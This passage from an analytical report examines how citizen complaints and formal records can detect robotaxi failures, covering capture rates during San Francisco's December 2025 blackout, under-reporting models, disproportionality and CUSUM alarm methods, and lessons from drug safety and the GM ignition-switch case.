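The two kinds of report are sometimes most useful together. Three days after the July 2023 phone call about bunching outside the Moody Center, a police officer reported that Cruise cars were driving into the road closures around the arena during events. This may partly explain the jam the caller described.

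## How many failures are reported, and by whom

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed down, so some cars stood still at dark intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., according to Waymo's (2026) account to the California Public Utilities Commission.

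The city and the company both later published counts for that evening, which is rare. Together they give a rough estimate of the capture rate, the share of actual events that appear in a given record.

### The power cut of December 2025

SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents that people had reported between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events, in which a car stops for at least two minutes and needs outside help to proceed. There was about one reported incident for every 38 stoppage events.

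Many of those stops may have been hard to notice, because more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. That leaves at most about 64 in which someone had to go and move the car. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, put the number of retrievals at 63 or more. The 42 reports are equal to about two thirds of the number of retrievals.

Neither figure is a true capture rate. Waymo counted only stops inside the area without power, and its count began and ended earlier than the city's. A quarter of the reported incidents involved several cars, so one report could cover four or five stops. Waymo's count also includes cars waiting behind another stationary vehicle or in a congested merge, and its retrievals include cars parked out of the way. The 42 incidents aren't a subset of the retrievals, because a resident may report a blocked lane just before the car drives off.

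These differences could change the estimate a lot. Suppose that half of the stops got in nobody's way, and that each of the ten or so reports about several cars covered four cars. The city would then have heard about 72 of the roughly 800 remaining stops, or 9%, which is more than triple the 2.6% estimate. These assumptions are no less plausible than the ones behind 2.6%, which treat every stop as worth reporting and every report as covering one car. Under both sets of assumptions, most stops went unreported.

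Reporting during an emergency is also a poor guide to reporting on an ordinary day. The city's 911 operators took about 40% more calls than average, and staff were too busy to write everything down. But a stalled car is more noticeable when traffic is already bad. Waymo hasn't published its number of stops for the previous Saturday, so the sevenfold rise in reports could reflect a threefold rise in stops or a twentyfold one.

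Residents supplied most of the reports. By SFMTA's count, 32 came from calls to 311, seven from calls to 911, three from fire department leaders and three from transit operators. These add up to 45, which is more than the number of incidents, perhaps because a few were reported through two channels. In Austin's log, by contrast, police and firefighters made 42% of the reports. Seven of San Francisco's incidents involved a blocked transit vehicle, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes, but transit operators reported only three incidents.

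The company's list was incomplete too. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, but the city's records show at least four such incidents. The city also knew that a disabled Waymo had delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A log of stops would show how long the car stood there, but not necessarily that an ambulance was waiting behind it.

The complaints gave little useful warning during the blackout. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that the first 311 call about a stalled Waymo came at about 2:30 p.m. That was well before the backlog of requests, but a single call about a stalled car was not unusual in San Francisco. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service. Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which should be much faster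 than waiting for residents to call.

### Two lists of different events

In August 2023 the state commission asked San Francisco, Cruise and Waymo how often driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly. The city didn't know, but it had records of almost 600 reported incidents since driverless operations began, which its *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) describes as "likely a fraction of actual incidents".

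In the CPUC transcript *Status Conference* (2023), the companies answered with the number of times they had retrieved stuck cars. Cruise reported 177 retrievals between 1 January and 18 July. Waymo reported 58 in the first half of the year, counting only trips with a member of the public on board and stops that other road users would probably not have expected.

The city's count of events and the companies' may not be comparable, although the city's appears more than twice as large. A city official said that she and her colleagues had reviewed a handful of incidents with the companies, and that none was classed as a retrieval or a fallback to a safe stop. The fire department had 55 written reports of interference that year. Cruise searched its 177 retrievals for keywords and found two that involved first responders, and Waymo found four in its own data.

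The gap arises partly because some failures that firefighters complain about don't require anyone to retrieve the vehicle, such as when a robotaxi drives into a fire scene and then leaves under its own power. A capture rate therefore has to be calculated separately for each kind of failure, using a company record that includes that kind.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Cities have the same difficulty with ordinary 311 requests. If a district has few reports of dangerous trees, either its trees are in good condition or its residents don't report the dangerous ones. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to distinguish these explanations without an outside record of what happened. They used duplicate reports of the same problem, which city agencies commonly log.

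The first report of a fallen tree shows that the problem exists. After that, further reports show how readily people report it. If the second and third calls come quickly, the first one probably did too. So the researchers start a clock at the first report and stop it when the city inspects the tree or works on it, or after 100 days at most in their main analysis. They then count the reports that arrived while the clock was running. In the simplest version, the reporting rate for a type of problem is:

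r = further reports ÷ total time on the clock

The number of further reports counted depends on when the observation period ends. If someone ended it just before the second report, the count would always be zero, however keen the callers were.

The method assumes that people report independently of each other and at a constant average rate for as long as the problem lasts (a Poisson process). It also requires the city to record which reports are about the same problem. Two calls from one person aren't independent, so the researchers removed repeat callers, using anonymised identities from New York's parks department. They also allowed for problems that only one person would ever report, such as a tree that one resident wants pruned. The model put about two thirds of incidents in that group.

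The New York data consisted of 223,416 requests about street trees between mid-2017 and mid-2020, which came down to 81,638 usable incidents. These are some of the estimated average delays between a problem arising and the first report of it:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
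| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People report dangerous and visible problems sooner, but reports of the same hazard take about twice as long to reach the city from Queens as from Manhattan. Complaints may therefore give less lead time as an early warning, because the first complaint may come long after the first failure. The delay depends on where the failure happened.

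Liu and colleagues checked the estimates against Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. Most of the damage happened within a few hours, so the true delays were approximately known. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on a usual day. Across 30 groups of incidents sorted by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, but for individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore good at estimating the average reporting delay for a type of problem but poor at dating a single incident. It also slightly overestimated the delays, probably because people report more readily after a storm, when the city asks them to.

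### Why complaints favour long stops

The same model gives the chance that anyone reports an event at all. Let r be the reporting rate and T the time the event lasts. Divide T into n short slices. The chance that nobody reports during one slice is about 1 − rT/n, so the chance that nobody reports during any of them is (1 − rT/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT). Hence:

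P(reported) = 1 − exp(−rT)

Suppose a city followed ten stalled robotaxis for a total of 200 minutes after the first report of each, and received four further reports. The reporting rate, r, would be 4 ÷ 200, or 0.02 per minute. At that rate, someone would report about 4% of two-minute stops, 15% of eight-minute stops and 70% of hour-long stops. The rate is invented, but at any constant rate, longer stops are more likely to be reported.

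The effect on a city's records can be large. Take 1,000 stops, most of them short:

| Length of stop | Stops | Stops that someone reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 900 | 35 |
| 8 minutes | 90 | 13 |
| 60 minutes | 10 | 7 |

Hour-long stops are 1% of all stops but about one in eight of those reported. An analyst who relied on the reports would think the average stop lasted nearly 11 minutes, when it lasted about three. If she counted calls rather than incidents, hour-long stops would make up almost a fifth of her data.

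This bias is partly welcome, because a car that blocks a street for an hour usually does more harm than one that hesitates for two minutes. But it is a serious drawback for early warning. If a new software fault causes many brief stops before it causes long ones, the complaints will mostly miss the early stage.

A method built on trees suits a robotaxi that stands in a bus lane for 40 minutes fairly well, since many strangers pass the car and any of them might call. But the reporting rate probably isn't constant. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that drivers will go around a single stalled Waymo, and that people call 311 once several have stacked up. Passengers on a blocked bus also talk to each other, and when one calls, the rest may not. Two calls about a Waymo at the same corner, half an hour apart, may also concern different cars, whereas a tree stays at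 its address.

The model does not work for brief failures. A near miss may last two seconds, so the model would put its chance of being reported near zero, yet people do report near misses because they call afterwards. Counting witnesses makes more sense. If 30 people see a robotaxi run a red light and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 26%. With two witnesses, it is 2%. Complaints should therefore be better at revealing faults that occur on busy streets in daytime than on empty roads at night.

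San Francisco could measure directly, without a model, how often people report stalled cars. It would need to match its reports to the confidential list of stops that Waymo sends the state, then calculate what share of two-minute, ten-minute and hour-long stops drew a complaint.

### Which neighbourhoods report

Liu and colleagues also compared reporting rates with census data, one characteristic at a time, after adjusting for the type and severity of the problem. Reporting rates were 5.8% higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of white residents, about 5% higher with the same increase in income per head, and 8% higher with the same increase in population density. Areas with more college graduates also reported faster. Areas with a larger share of Black residents had rates about 4% lower, while those with a larger share of Hispanic residents had slightly higher rates.

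Areas with more renters reported faster, by about 5.5% per standard deviation, which may be unexpected because homeowners have a financial interest in the state of their street. The study can't explain this result, and it makes no causal claims about any of these characteristics. It also compares neighbourhoods rather than people, so the renters may not have been the ones who reported.

Small effects can add up when they coincide. The researchers found that people in downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems at three times the rate of people in Queens. Their measure of how social characteristics affect reporting also rose with voter turnout, which suggests that using 311 is partly a form of civic participation. They think trust in government probably affects reporting, but they didn't measure it. Their main results don't cover language either, and the figure for Hispanic residents would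 be a poor substitute.

The findings differ somewhat between cities. In Chicago, the researchers analysed requests to the transportation and water departments, drawn from a set of about 949,000. Density and the share of Black residents had effects in the same direction as in New York, but some of the other characteristics did not. The researchers also cite work from India in which marginalised communities tend to use formal channels, such as reporting systems, while dominant groups rely on informal ones. A correction based on reports about New York's trees could therefore make San Francisco's robotaxi data worse.

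Studies disagree partly about method. Many earlier researchers assumed that problems occur equally often everywhere, so they took fewer reports to mean less willingness to report. Others estimated the true number of problems from outside data, which are expensive to collect and may not exist for a particular type of incident. In New York, areas with more reported incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower reporting rates by the duplicate method, so reported incidents per tree would have been a misleading measure of willingness to report.

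A later approach uses location instead of duplicates. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) examines street floods in New York and separates the chance of a flood from the chance that someone reports one. Floods cluster, so an area with no reports may well be flooded if most of the areas around it have reports. The researchers fitted the model to reports from the start of the storm until 8% of census tracts had at least one, which took about four hours, and tested it on later reports. One version of the model let the reporting rate vary with the makeup of the population, and another held it constant.

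That approach would suit some robotaxi failures better than others. During the power cut, the map of 311 complaints matched the map of the outage, so a similar model might have helped to estimate how many cars had stalled on blocks where nobody called. A fault in how the cars respond to school buses wouldn't cluster that way, and few complaints from one neighbourhood beside many from the next would be weak evidence of anything.

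These studies may also apply less well to robotaxis because the people who report a dangerous tree mostly live or work near it, while a robotaxi's witnesses may be passing through on a bus. City staff can report failures that residents don't. In 2023 San Francisco's fire chief told the commission that most of her department's incidents with driverless cars were in the Tenderloin, which she described as home to the city's poorest people and the country's busiest fire engine. The fire crews' reports would be more valuable if residents there are less likely to call 311, as the New York results suggest but don't prove.

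### Repeat complainers, campaigns and publicity

Complaints can also overstate a problem when a few people file most of them. In 2015, Reagan National Airport near Washington received 8,760 complaints about aircraft noise, and 6,852 of them (78%) came from two people at one address. At nearby Dulles, one person made 1,024 of the 1,223 complaints. These figures come from *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (Dourado and Russell, 2016), as reported by DCist. The study also found that one caller made 73% of Denver's complaints that year and that three callers made 88% of those about Los Angeles International in a single month, according to Planetizen's *Surprisingly Few People Make a Lot of Airport Noise Complaints*.

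If the household near Reagan National had moved away, the airport's complaints would have fallen by more than three quarters with no change in the flights. This would have looked like a large improvement to a city that tracked only the total.

Dourado and Russell argued that noise policy gives too much weight to a few people. Their paper came from the Mercatus Center, which MPR News' *Researchers* (2016) calls a generally anti-regulation organisation. Their argument goes further than their figures, because the concentration of complaints doesn't show that the noise was harmless. A spokesman for the airport authority called the complaints "completely valid", according to Fox News. The main complainant disputes how many were his, as Plane & Pilot's *Astronaut Files Thousands Of Airport Noise Complaints* reports. Around Minneapolis–Saint Paul airport, Friedt and Cohen found that complaints reliably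 measured how much the noise annoyed residents and were associated with lower house prices.

These findings are compatible, because complaints may show where noise is a problem even if the number of calls is a poor measure of how many people mind it. The same applies to robotaxi complaints. A resident opposite a depot who reports 50 blocked driveways may be describing 50 real events, and an engineer would want all 50 reports. But an analyst who wants to know whether the fault extends beyond that street should count the resident once.

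SFMTA's merging of duplicate reports wouldn't solve this problem, because a persistent complainer calls about many different incidents. To spot persistent complainers, a city needs to know which reports came from the same person, which is harder when people can complain anonymously.

Organised campaigns are harder to assess. Ride-hail drivers have an interest in how regulators treat robotaxis, and in January 2026 their union rallied outside the commission's offices before a hearing on the power cut. One driver testified that he was stuck in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. He had a motive to complain, but Waymo could check whether one of its cars had stopped where he said. A campaign affects the reliability of complaint counts more than that of individual reports, because it can raise the number of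 complaints in a week when the cars drove no differently.

News coverage can have the same effect. Quiet Skies Coalition's *Complaints about airplane noise rise at Reagan National, Dulles* (2023) quotes officials at the two Washington airports as saying that heightened media attention and weather patterns affect how many people complain, and that residents who file hundreds of complaints can inflate the numbers. The point about publicity is plausible, even though airport officials have reasons to play down complaints. After a widely shared video of a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, people who would once have ignored a stalled car may report it. Some will also report things they saw weeks earlier, so it helps to record the dates of the event and the complaint separately.

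Growing familiarity with driverless cars probably has opposing effects on reporting. People may report a driverless car because it is strange, and stop when they get used to it. They may also learn over time that the city accepts such reports. Austin's log can't show which effect is stronger, because its reports slowed at the same time as Cruise left.

### Dividing by exposure

Austin's case shows why a count of complaints means little on its own. Roughly speaking:

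complaints = miles driven × failures per mile × capture rate

Complaints may double because the cars are driving worse, because they are driving twice as much, or because people have become twice as willing to report problems. The amount a system is used is called its exposure. Robotaxis in San Francisco made 3,576 passenger trips in March 2022 and 400,731 in December 2024, a 112-fold increase, according to SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025). If complaints had grown fiftyfold over the same period, the number per trip would have fallen by more than half.

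At the 2023 hearing, the city reported the number of incidents, while the companies reported rates per mile. A city official said that things were "not getting better" and that June had brought the highest number of reported incidents of all kinds. Cruise said that its retrievals had fallen to one every 30,000 miles in June, from an average of about one every 11,500 since January. Waymo reported an 80% drop in its own rate for June compared with earlier in the year. All of these statements could be true, because the city and the companies used different measures and counted different kinds of event. Residents have good reason to care about the total, but an engineer looking for a new fault needs the rate.

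For interference with fire crews, the number of times the cars met a crew would be a better measure of exposure than miles. Cruise told the CPUC that its cars had encountered emergency scenes 168,000 times between January and mid-July 2023, and had got through 98 to 99% of them without help. Waymo estimated one encounter with an active emergency vehicle per hundred miles. Cruise's figures work out at one every 12 or 13 miles, so the two companies almost certainly defined an encounter differently. Dividing the fire department's 55 reports by either company's figure would give a very low rate, but comparing the companies on that basis would be a mistake.

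Exposure data, such as trip counts, are often unavailable. Waymo stopped publishing its local trip numbers in 2025, when it was the only company licensed to run a commercial robotaxi service in San Francisco. SFCTA found that the first reports under the state's new data rules were heavily redacted, and that the commission had left some confidentiality claims "under review" for more than three years. SFCTA had designed a system that would let companies expand as their cars met safety targets, but it had to demonstrate the system on made-up data because the real data were inadequate.

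Partial mileage figures can be worse than none. Companies reported 9.1 million miles of autonomous testing in California in 2023 and 4.5 million in 2024, but these figures leave out commercial service. They probably fell because Waymo had moved more of its driving from testing into that category. Dividing complaints by testing miles alone would therefore make the complaint rate appear to soar. California's 2026 rules on mileage should help the state's own analysts, and cumulative totals, such as the 21 million miles Waymo gives for Austin, are also of some use. But to interpret a jump in complaints in March, a city needs to know how far the cars drove that month.

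The chance that someone reports a stalled car also depends on how long it stands still. In January 2026 Waymo cited trade secrets in refusing to tell the commission how many cars had stalled in the power cut, Axios reported. It released the number three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, its representatives still declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. Without those durations, nobody outside the company can tell whether San Franciscans reported most of the long blockages that evening or only a few stops of various lengths.

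A city that can't get the mileage can still compare different types of complaints in the same month. More driving should increase all types by about the same proportion, so it wouldn't explain why complaints about school buses had tripled while those about blocked lanes stayed level.

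## Finding a failure mode among complaints

If complaints involving school buses tripled while those about blocked lanes stayed level, a city analyst would want to know quickly. She would have to merge reports of the same event, sort them by what the car did, adjust for how much each fleet drove, test for anything unusual, and have someone read the reports that triggered any alarm. Drug and vehicle regulators have searched complaints in similar ways for decades, so their experience gives some idea of what a city could expect.

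### Merging duplicates

The analyst first groups reports from 311, 911 and city staff into events and records how many people reported each one. She might merge reports about the same company's cars if they came from the same block within 30 minutes. But this rule would combine two cars that stalled at one corner 20 minutes apart, and could split a two-hour blockage into several events. These errors matter most while the counts are small.

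Drug regulators can find duplicate reports more easily because their reports carry case numbers. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used these numbers to remove 3,363,487 duplicates from 21,645,384 records, or about 16%. A bus driver's report and a passenger's 311 call about the same robotaxi share no case number, so the city has to match them by time and place.

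### Sorting reports by behaviour

Each event then needs a label for what the car did, such as "passed a stopped school bus" or "blocked a lane". This is safer than labeling the faulty part, which the witness may get wrong. The NHTSA employee who first read vehicle owners' complaints estimated that 50 to 75% named the wrong part, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). Owners had to choose from 18 parts that NHTSA's website didn't define.

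The simplest way to sort a large number of complaints is to search for keywords. *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS* (2022) searched for phrases such as "lane keep assist" and "automatic braking" in 440,999 complaints that NHTSA received between October 2015 and May 2021. Such a search misses a complaint that says only that the car stopped dead for no reason. It can also flag too many complaints. When New York's health department used software to look for food poisoning in restaurant reviews, 44% of the reviews it flagged were irrelevant, including ones like "I didn't get sick at all after my meal".

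Classifiers that learn from examples can do better. *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews* (2017) tested one that looks for hazardous products. More than 85% of the reviews it flagged described a hazard, and it found more than 80% of the reviews that described one. Earlier classifiers for vehicle defects had been right 62 to 77% of the time. But when a fault is rare, even an accurate classifier can return mostly wrong results. Suppose 10 of 1,000 complaints concern school buses, and the software finds eight of them but also mislabels 2% of the rest. It will return about 28 complaints, about 20 of them wrong.

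Large language models can sort text without training examples, which is useful for a new fault that nobody has labelled. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026), a paper on complaints about banks and lenders, cites earlier comparisons in which some models did this well and improved when the prompt included similar complaints with their correct labels. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) compares models' labels for police descriptions of crashes with the official ones and measures how often each model declines to answer. A city should want a model that sometimes declines, because a complaint that reads only "dangerous driverless car" has no correct label.

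Accuracy scores can be misleading when many of the texts are duplicates. *The record is part of the task* (2026) tested classifiers on 16,626 US vehicle recalls in 16 categories. In 39% of the recalls, the text describing the safety risk was an exact copy of another recall's, so a classifier could have scored well by memorising sentences. The researchers prevented this by never using the same text for both training and testing. They also hid words that gave away the answer, since the descriptions often named the faulty component. Even so, the results may not apply to 311 complaints, which anyone can write, because recall notices are written by engineers and lawyers. A city would learn more by having staff label a few hundred of its own complaints and testing the software on them.

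A complaint's wording might also affect how a model treats it. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines whether the wording of a bank complaint changes a language model's decision when the facts are the same. If a model took fluent complaints more seriously, this would add to existing differences between neighbourhoods in who reports. Privacy is another concern. *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (2025) compared only models that can run on local computers, because police officers often put names and licence numbers in crash reports. Residents may do the same in their complaints.

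Software cannot reliably separate categories that overlap. *AI Appeals Processor* (2026) sorts Russian citizens' letters to government into types that include "complaint" and "application", but a report of a violation can legally count as an application. Austin's broad "safety issue" label also overlaps with other categories.

### Adjusting for exposure

Next, the analyst divides the sorted counts by each company's mileage, if she can get it. Changes in how readily people complain can still distort the result, a problem shared by researchers who track AI incidents in general. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which includes autonomous vehicles as a case study, treats incident counts as a noisy signal rather than a measure of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes estimating trends in harm and exposure separately.

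Miles are a poor measure of exposure to school buses, as they are for fire crews. A company that drives mostly at night will rarely encounter a stopped bus, so it will pass few of them even if its software is bad. School-day miles would be a better measure, but a city is unlikely to have that figure.

### Disproportionality

Drug regulators usually don't know how many people take a medicine, so they compare the mix of complaints instead. If a drug accounts for an unusually large share of reports about liver damage, say, they look closer. The commonest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, define it as:

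PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here is an invented example for robotaxis, with the letters in their places:

| | Reports about school buses | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 12 (a) | 48 (b) | 60 |
| Other operators | 6 (c) | 234 (d) | 240 |

School buses account for 20% of operator A's reports and 2.5% of the other operators', so the PRR is 8. Since the numbers are small, the analyst should calculate a margin of error. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes the usual approximation, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 20. Regulators commonly take a closer look if there are at least three reports and the bottom of the interval is above 1. Operator A easily meets both conditions.

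The PRR depends on how many other reports a company receives, so a PRR of 8 doesn't mean that operator A's cars pass school buses eight times as often. If the company fixed a different fault and its other reports fell from 48 to 12, school buses would make up half of its reports and its PRR would rise to 20, even though its cars behaved no differently around buses. A company with 1,200 reports, 30 of them about school buses, would look normal, with a PRR of 1 against the same competitors, because it received so many other complaints.

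The comparison also fails if every company has the same fault, or if there are few companies to compare. After Cruise left Austin, for example, the city had little to compare Waymo's reports with. It could have used reports about Waymo in Phoenix, but only if both cities sorted their complaints the same way.

An analyst who makes many comparisons will also find some differences by chance. If she checks ten behaviours for each of three operators every month, she makes 360 comparisons a year. Even if nothing were wrong, roughly 2.5% of them would pass the interval test. That is nine false alarms a year, although requiring at least three reports would remove some. Tan and colleagues review methods that reduce this problem. Some set a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons, and others pull ratios based on few reports towards 1.

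### Alarms for change over time

A new fault may first appear as a small but persistent rise. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects this by adding up each week's excess over what is normal. Suppose a city usually gets two complaints a week about cars blocking fire engines. The analyst updates a running total every week:

new total = old total + this week's complaints − 3

If the result is negative, she sets it to zero. She subtracts three rather than two so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate, and she raises an alarm when the total exceeds five.

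| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The alarm comes in week 7, although no single week was unusual. When complaints average two a week, about one week in 19 has five or more. If complaints arrive independently and the average stays at two, this rule gives a false alarm about once every eight years. A city that ran 30 such totals would get a false alarm about every 14 weeks. Raising the threshold would make false alarms rarer but would also delay real ones.

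The number of complaints treated as normal has to grow with the fleet, or extra driving alone will soon trigger an alarm. News coverage can also trigger one by prompting more complaints, and no formula will distinguish that increase from one caused by a software fault.

An alternative is a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks of the data. An ordinary test, repeated every week, will eventually give a false alarm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) applies sequential tests to individuals' reports about deployed systems to show when those reports indicate a systemic problem.

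### Human review

Someone then has to read the complaints behind the alarm and decide whether to drop the matter, wait for more reports or ask the company for its data. For operator A, the reviewer would check whether the 12 reports came from 12 places or from one badly marked bus stop, and whether the cars failed to stop at all or stopped and then moved off. Cutroneo and colleagues consider this step essential because a high ratio alone cannot confirm a safety problem with a drug.

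The reviewer can also use report quality to decide which alarm to investigate first. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* describes a scoring system that gives weight to disproportionality and to complete, recent reports from many countries. A city version might favour alarms based on complaints that include a photograph and an exact time and come from several neighbourhoods.

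Staff time is the main limit. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports a European research project's finding that the choice of statistic mattered less than the choice of threshold. A lower threshold detects faults earlier but produces more alarms to review. A city with one part-time analyst should probably set a high threshold and accept that it will miss some faults.

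### When complaints should come first

The lead time of complaints depends on how often people report a failure and how often it enters a formal database. Suppose the failure occurs L times a week, residents report a share p of these events, and a share q enters the database. Then the city receives Lp reports a week on average, and the mean wait for the first is 1/(Lp) weeks. If the analyst needs k reports to recognise a pattern, she waits k times as long. One well-documented crash may be enough for a federal investigator, so the mean waits are:

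complaints: k/(Lp) weeks

formal database: 1/(Lq) weeks

Complaints are earlier on average when k/(Lp) is smaller than 1/(Lq). Multiplying both sides by Lpq gives kq < p, so the condition is:

p > kq

Suppose there are ten failures a week, residents report 3% of them, and one in 1,000 ends in a reportable crash. If three complaints are enough to see the pattern, it becomes visible after an average of 3/(10 × 0.03) = 10 weeks, while the first crash takes 1/(10 × 0.001) = 100 weeks to appear in the database. If residents report only 0.2% of the failures, three complaints take 150 weeks and the crash appears first. At a reporting rate of 0.3%, both take 100 weeks.

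These numbers are invented, but 3% is plausible. It is close to the lower estimate for stalled Waymos in San Francisco's power cut, and UK doctors and patients are thought to report 2 to 4% of non-serious drug reactions, according to *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*.

The number of reports needed, k, matters as much as the share of incidents reported. Three reports may be enough when a car drives past a stopped school bus, because that failure is easy to recognise. Stalled cars are so common that an analyst might need 30 reports to notice a new cause. Collecting 30 complaints would take 100 weeks even at a reporting rate of 3%, so complaints would have no advantage. Vague complaints also delay detection, because a report that nobody can classify doesn't count towards k.

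The averages also don't show how much the order of events can vary by chance. Three complaints would come before the first crash about 91% of the time in the first example, and still about 30% of the time in the second.

The calculation assumes that failures happen at a constant rate, and that every failure has the same chance of causing a complaint and the same chance of causing a crash, regardless of the others. Neither assumption is quite true. One video can prompt several complaints in a day, and the failures that people notice may also be the ones most likely to end in a crash. The calculation also assumes that the analyst sees each complaint immediately. With ten failures a week, a month's delay would hardly matter. But if a much larger fleet had 1,000 failures a week, the mean wait would fall to less than a day for complaints and one week for the database. A city that reviewed its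 complaints monthly could then easily be slower than a company that has to report a serious crash within five days.

Companies must report stoppage events in California, so q is close to 1 and complaints can't satisfy the condition. Complaints can be earlier only because the companies file their reports quarterly.

### Drug side effects

The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested whether disproportionality saves time. Researchers applied the PRR, with the usual minimum of three reports, to reports from September 2003 to March 2007. They checked when it would have flagged 405 important side effects that regulators added to drugs' official descriptions in that period.

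The PRR would have flagged 217 of the side effects (54%) earlier than regulators did, and the average lead for those 217 was 2.45 years. It would have flagged 79 later and the other 109 not at all during the study. The method also raised 1,561 alarms that needed assessment, or 7.2 for each side effect it caught early. The researchers recommended adding it to existing methods, which included reading individual cases.

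The study began with side effects that proved important enough to list. The results are less encouraging when an analyst starts from the alarms. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, followed up 56 suspected new side effects that other researchers had published after disproportionality analyses. They found no study that confirmed any of them, and one that found no link. This suggests that producing alarms is much easier than finding someone to check them. It isn't a false alarm rate, because most of the 56 may never have been investigated.

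Patients in France took an average of 241 days to report adverse drug reactions, compared with 150 for health professionals, according to *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance*. But *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a review in which 11 to 35% of the reactions that patients reported were missing from professionals' voluntary reports. The French delays may not apply to robotaxi complaints, because a resident has less reason to wait than a patient who isn't sure what made her ill.

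### Social media as an early source

Researchers have also looked for drug side effects in social media posts that people never meant as reports. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Social Media*, reviewed 14 studies of drugs that regulators later restricted, relabelled or withdrew. Nine concluded that posts could reveal the problem three months to nine years before regulators acted. The other five had modest or negative results.

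Specialised patient forums did better than general sites. In one study that Lee and colleagues reviewed, researchers collected 935,246 Facebook and Twitter posts about ten drugs and found only six that described a possible, probable or certain case of the side effects they were looking for. In another, called WEB-RADR, social media scored between 0.47 and 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The World Health Organization's database of formal reports scored 0.64 to 0.69, which is also low. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* argues that better software might have found more, because WEB-RADR mainly looked for matching strings of text, a very basic method even then.

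The length of the lead also depends on the benchmark. Most of the nine favourable studies measured it against regulatory action, which may come years after the first formal report. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) used a stricter benchmark, reports to the FDA. It tested whether the number of posts on a patient website helped predict the number of FDA reports in later months, beyond what earlier FDA reports already predicted. The posts helped predict reports of heart problems with the diet drug sibutramine 11 months ahead, but they did not help for the cholesterol drug atorvastatin.

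The website's users were also poor judges of danger. They gave sibutramine an average rating of 4.0 out of 5 and atorvastatin 2.1, although the FDA had sibutramine withdrawn for causing heart attacks and strokes, and doctors generally consider atorvastatin safe. Only 2.5% of the posts about pain from atorvastatin described something serious, compared with 38.2% of the FDA reports.

### The GM ignition switch

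Vehicle complaints have sometimes preceded a recall by years, with little effect. In some General Motors cars, a knee brushing the key ring could turn the ignition switch out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the air bags. GM told NHTSA of its recall in February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

NHTSA had received a precise description more than ten years earlier. In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had cut out three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under codes that included "Exterior Lighting: Headlights: Switch". In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt wrote to the agency, identifying the ignition switch as the cause and warning, "Even with the slightest touch, the car will shut off while in motion."

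A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Chevrolet Cobalt crash searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about ignition switches turning off while the car was moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg. He concluded in February 2007 that the switch had probably kept the air bags from opening. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file that contained his report, but neither noted the connection between the switch and the air bags.

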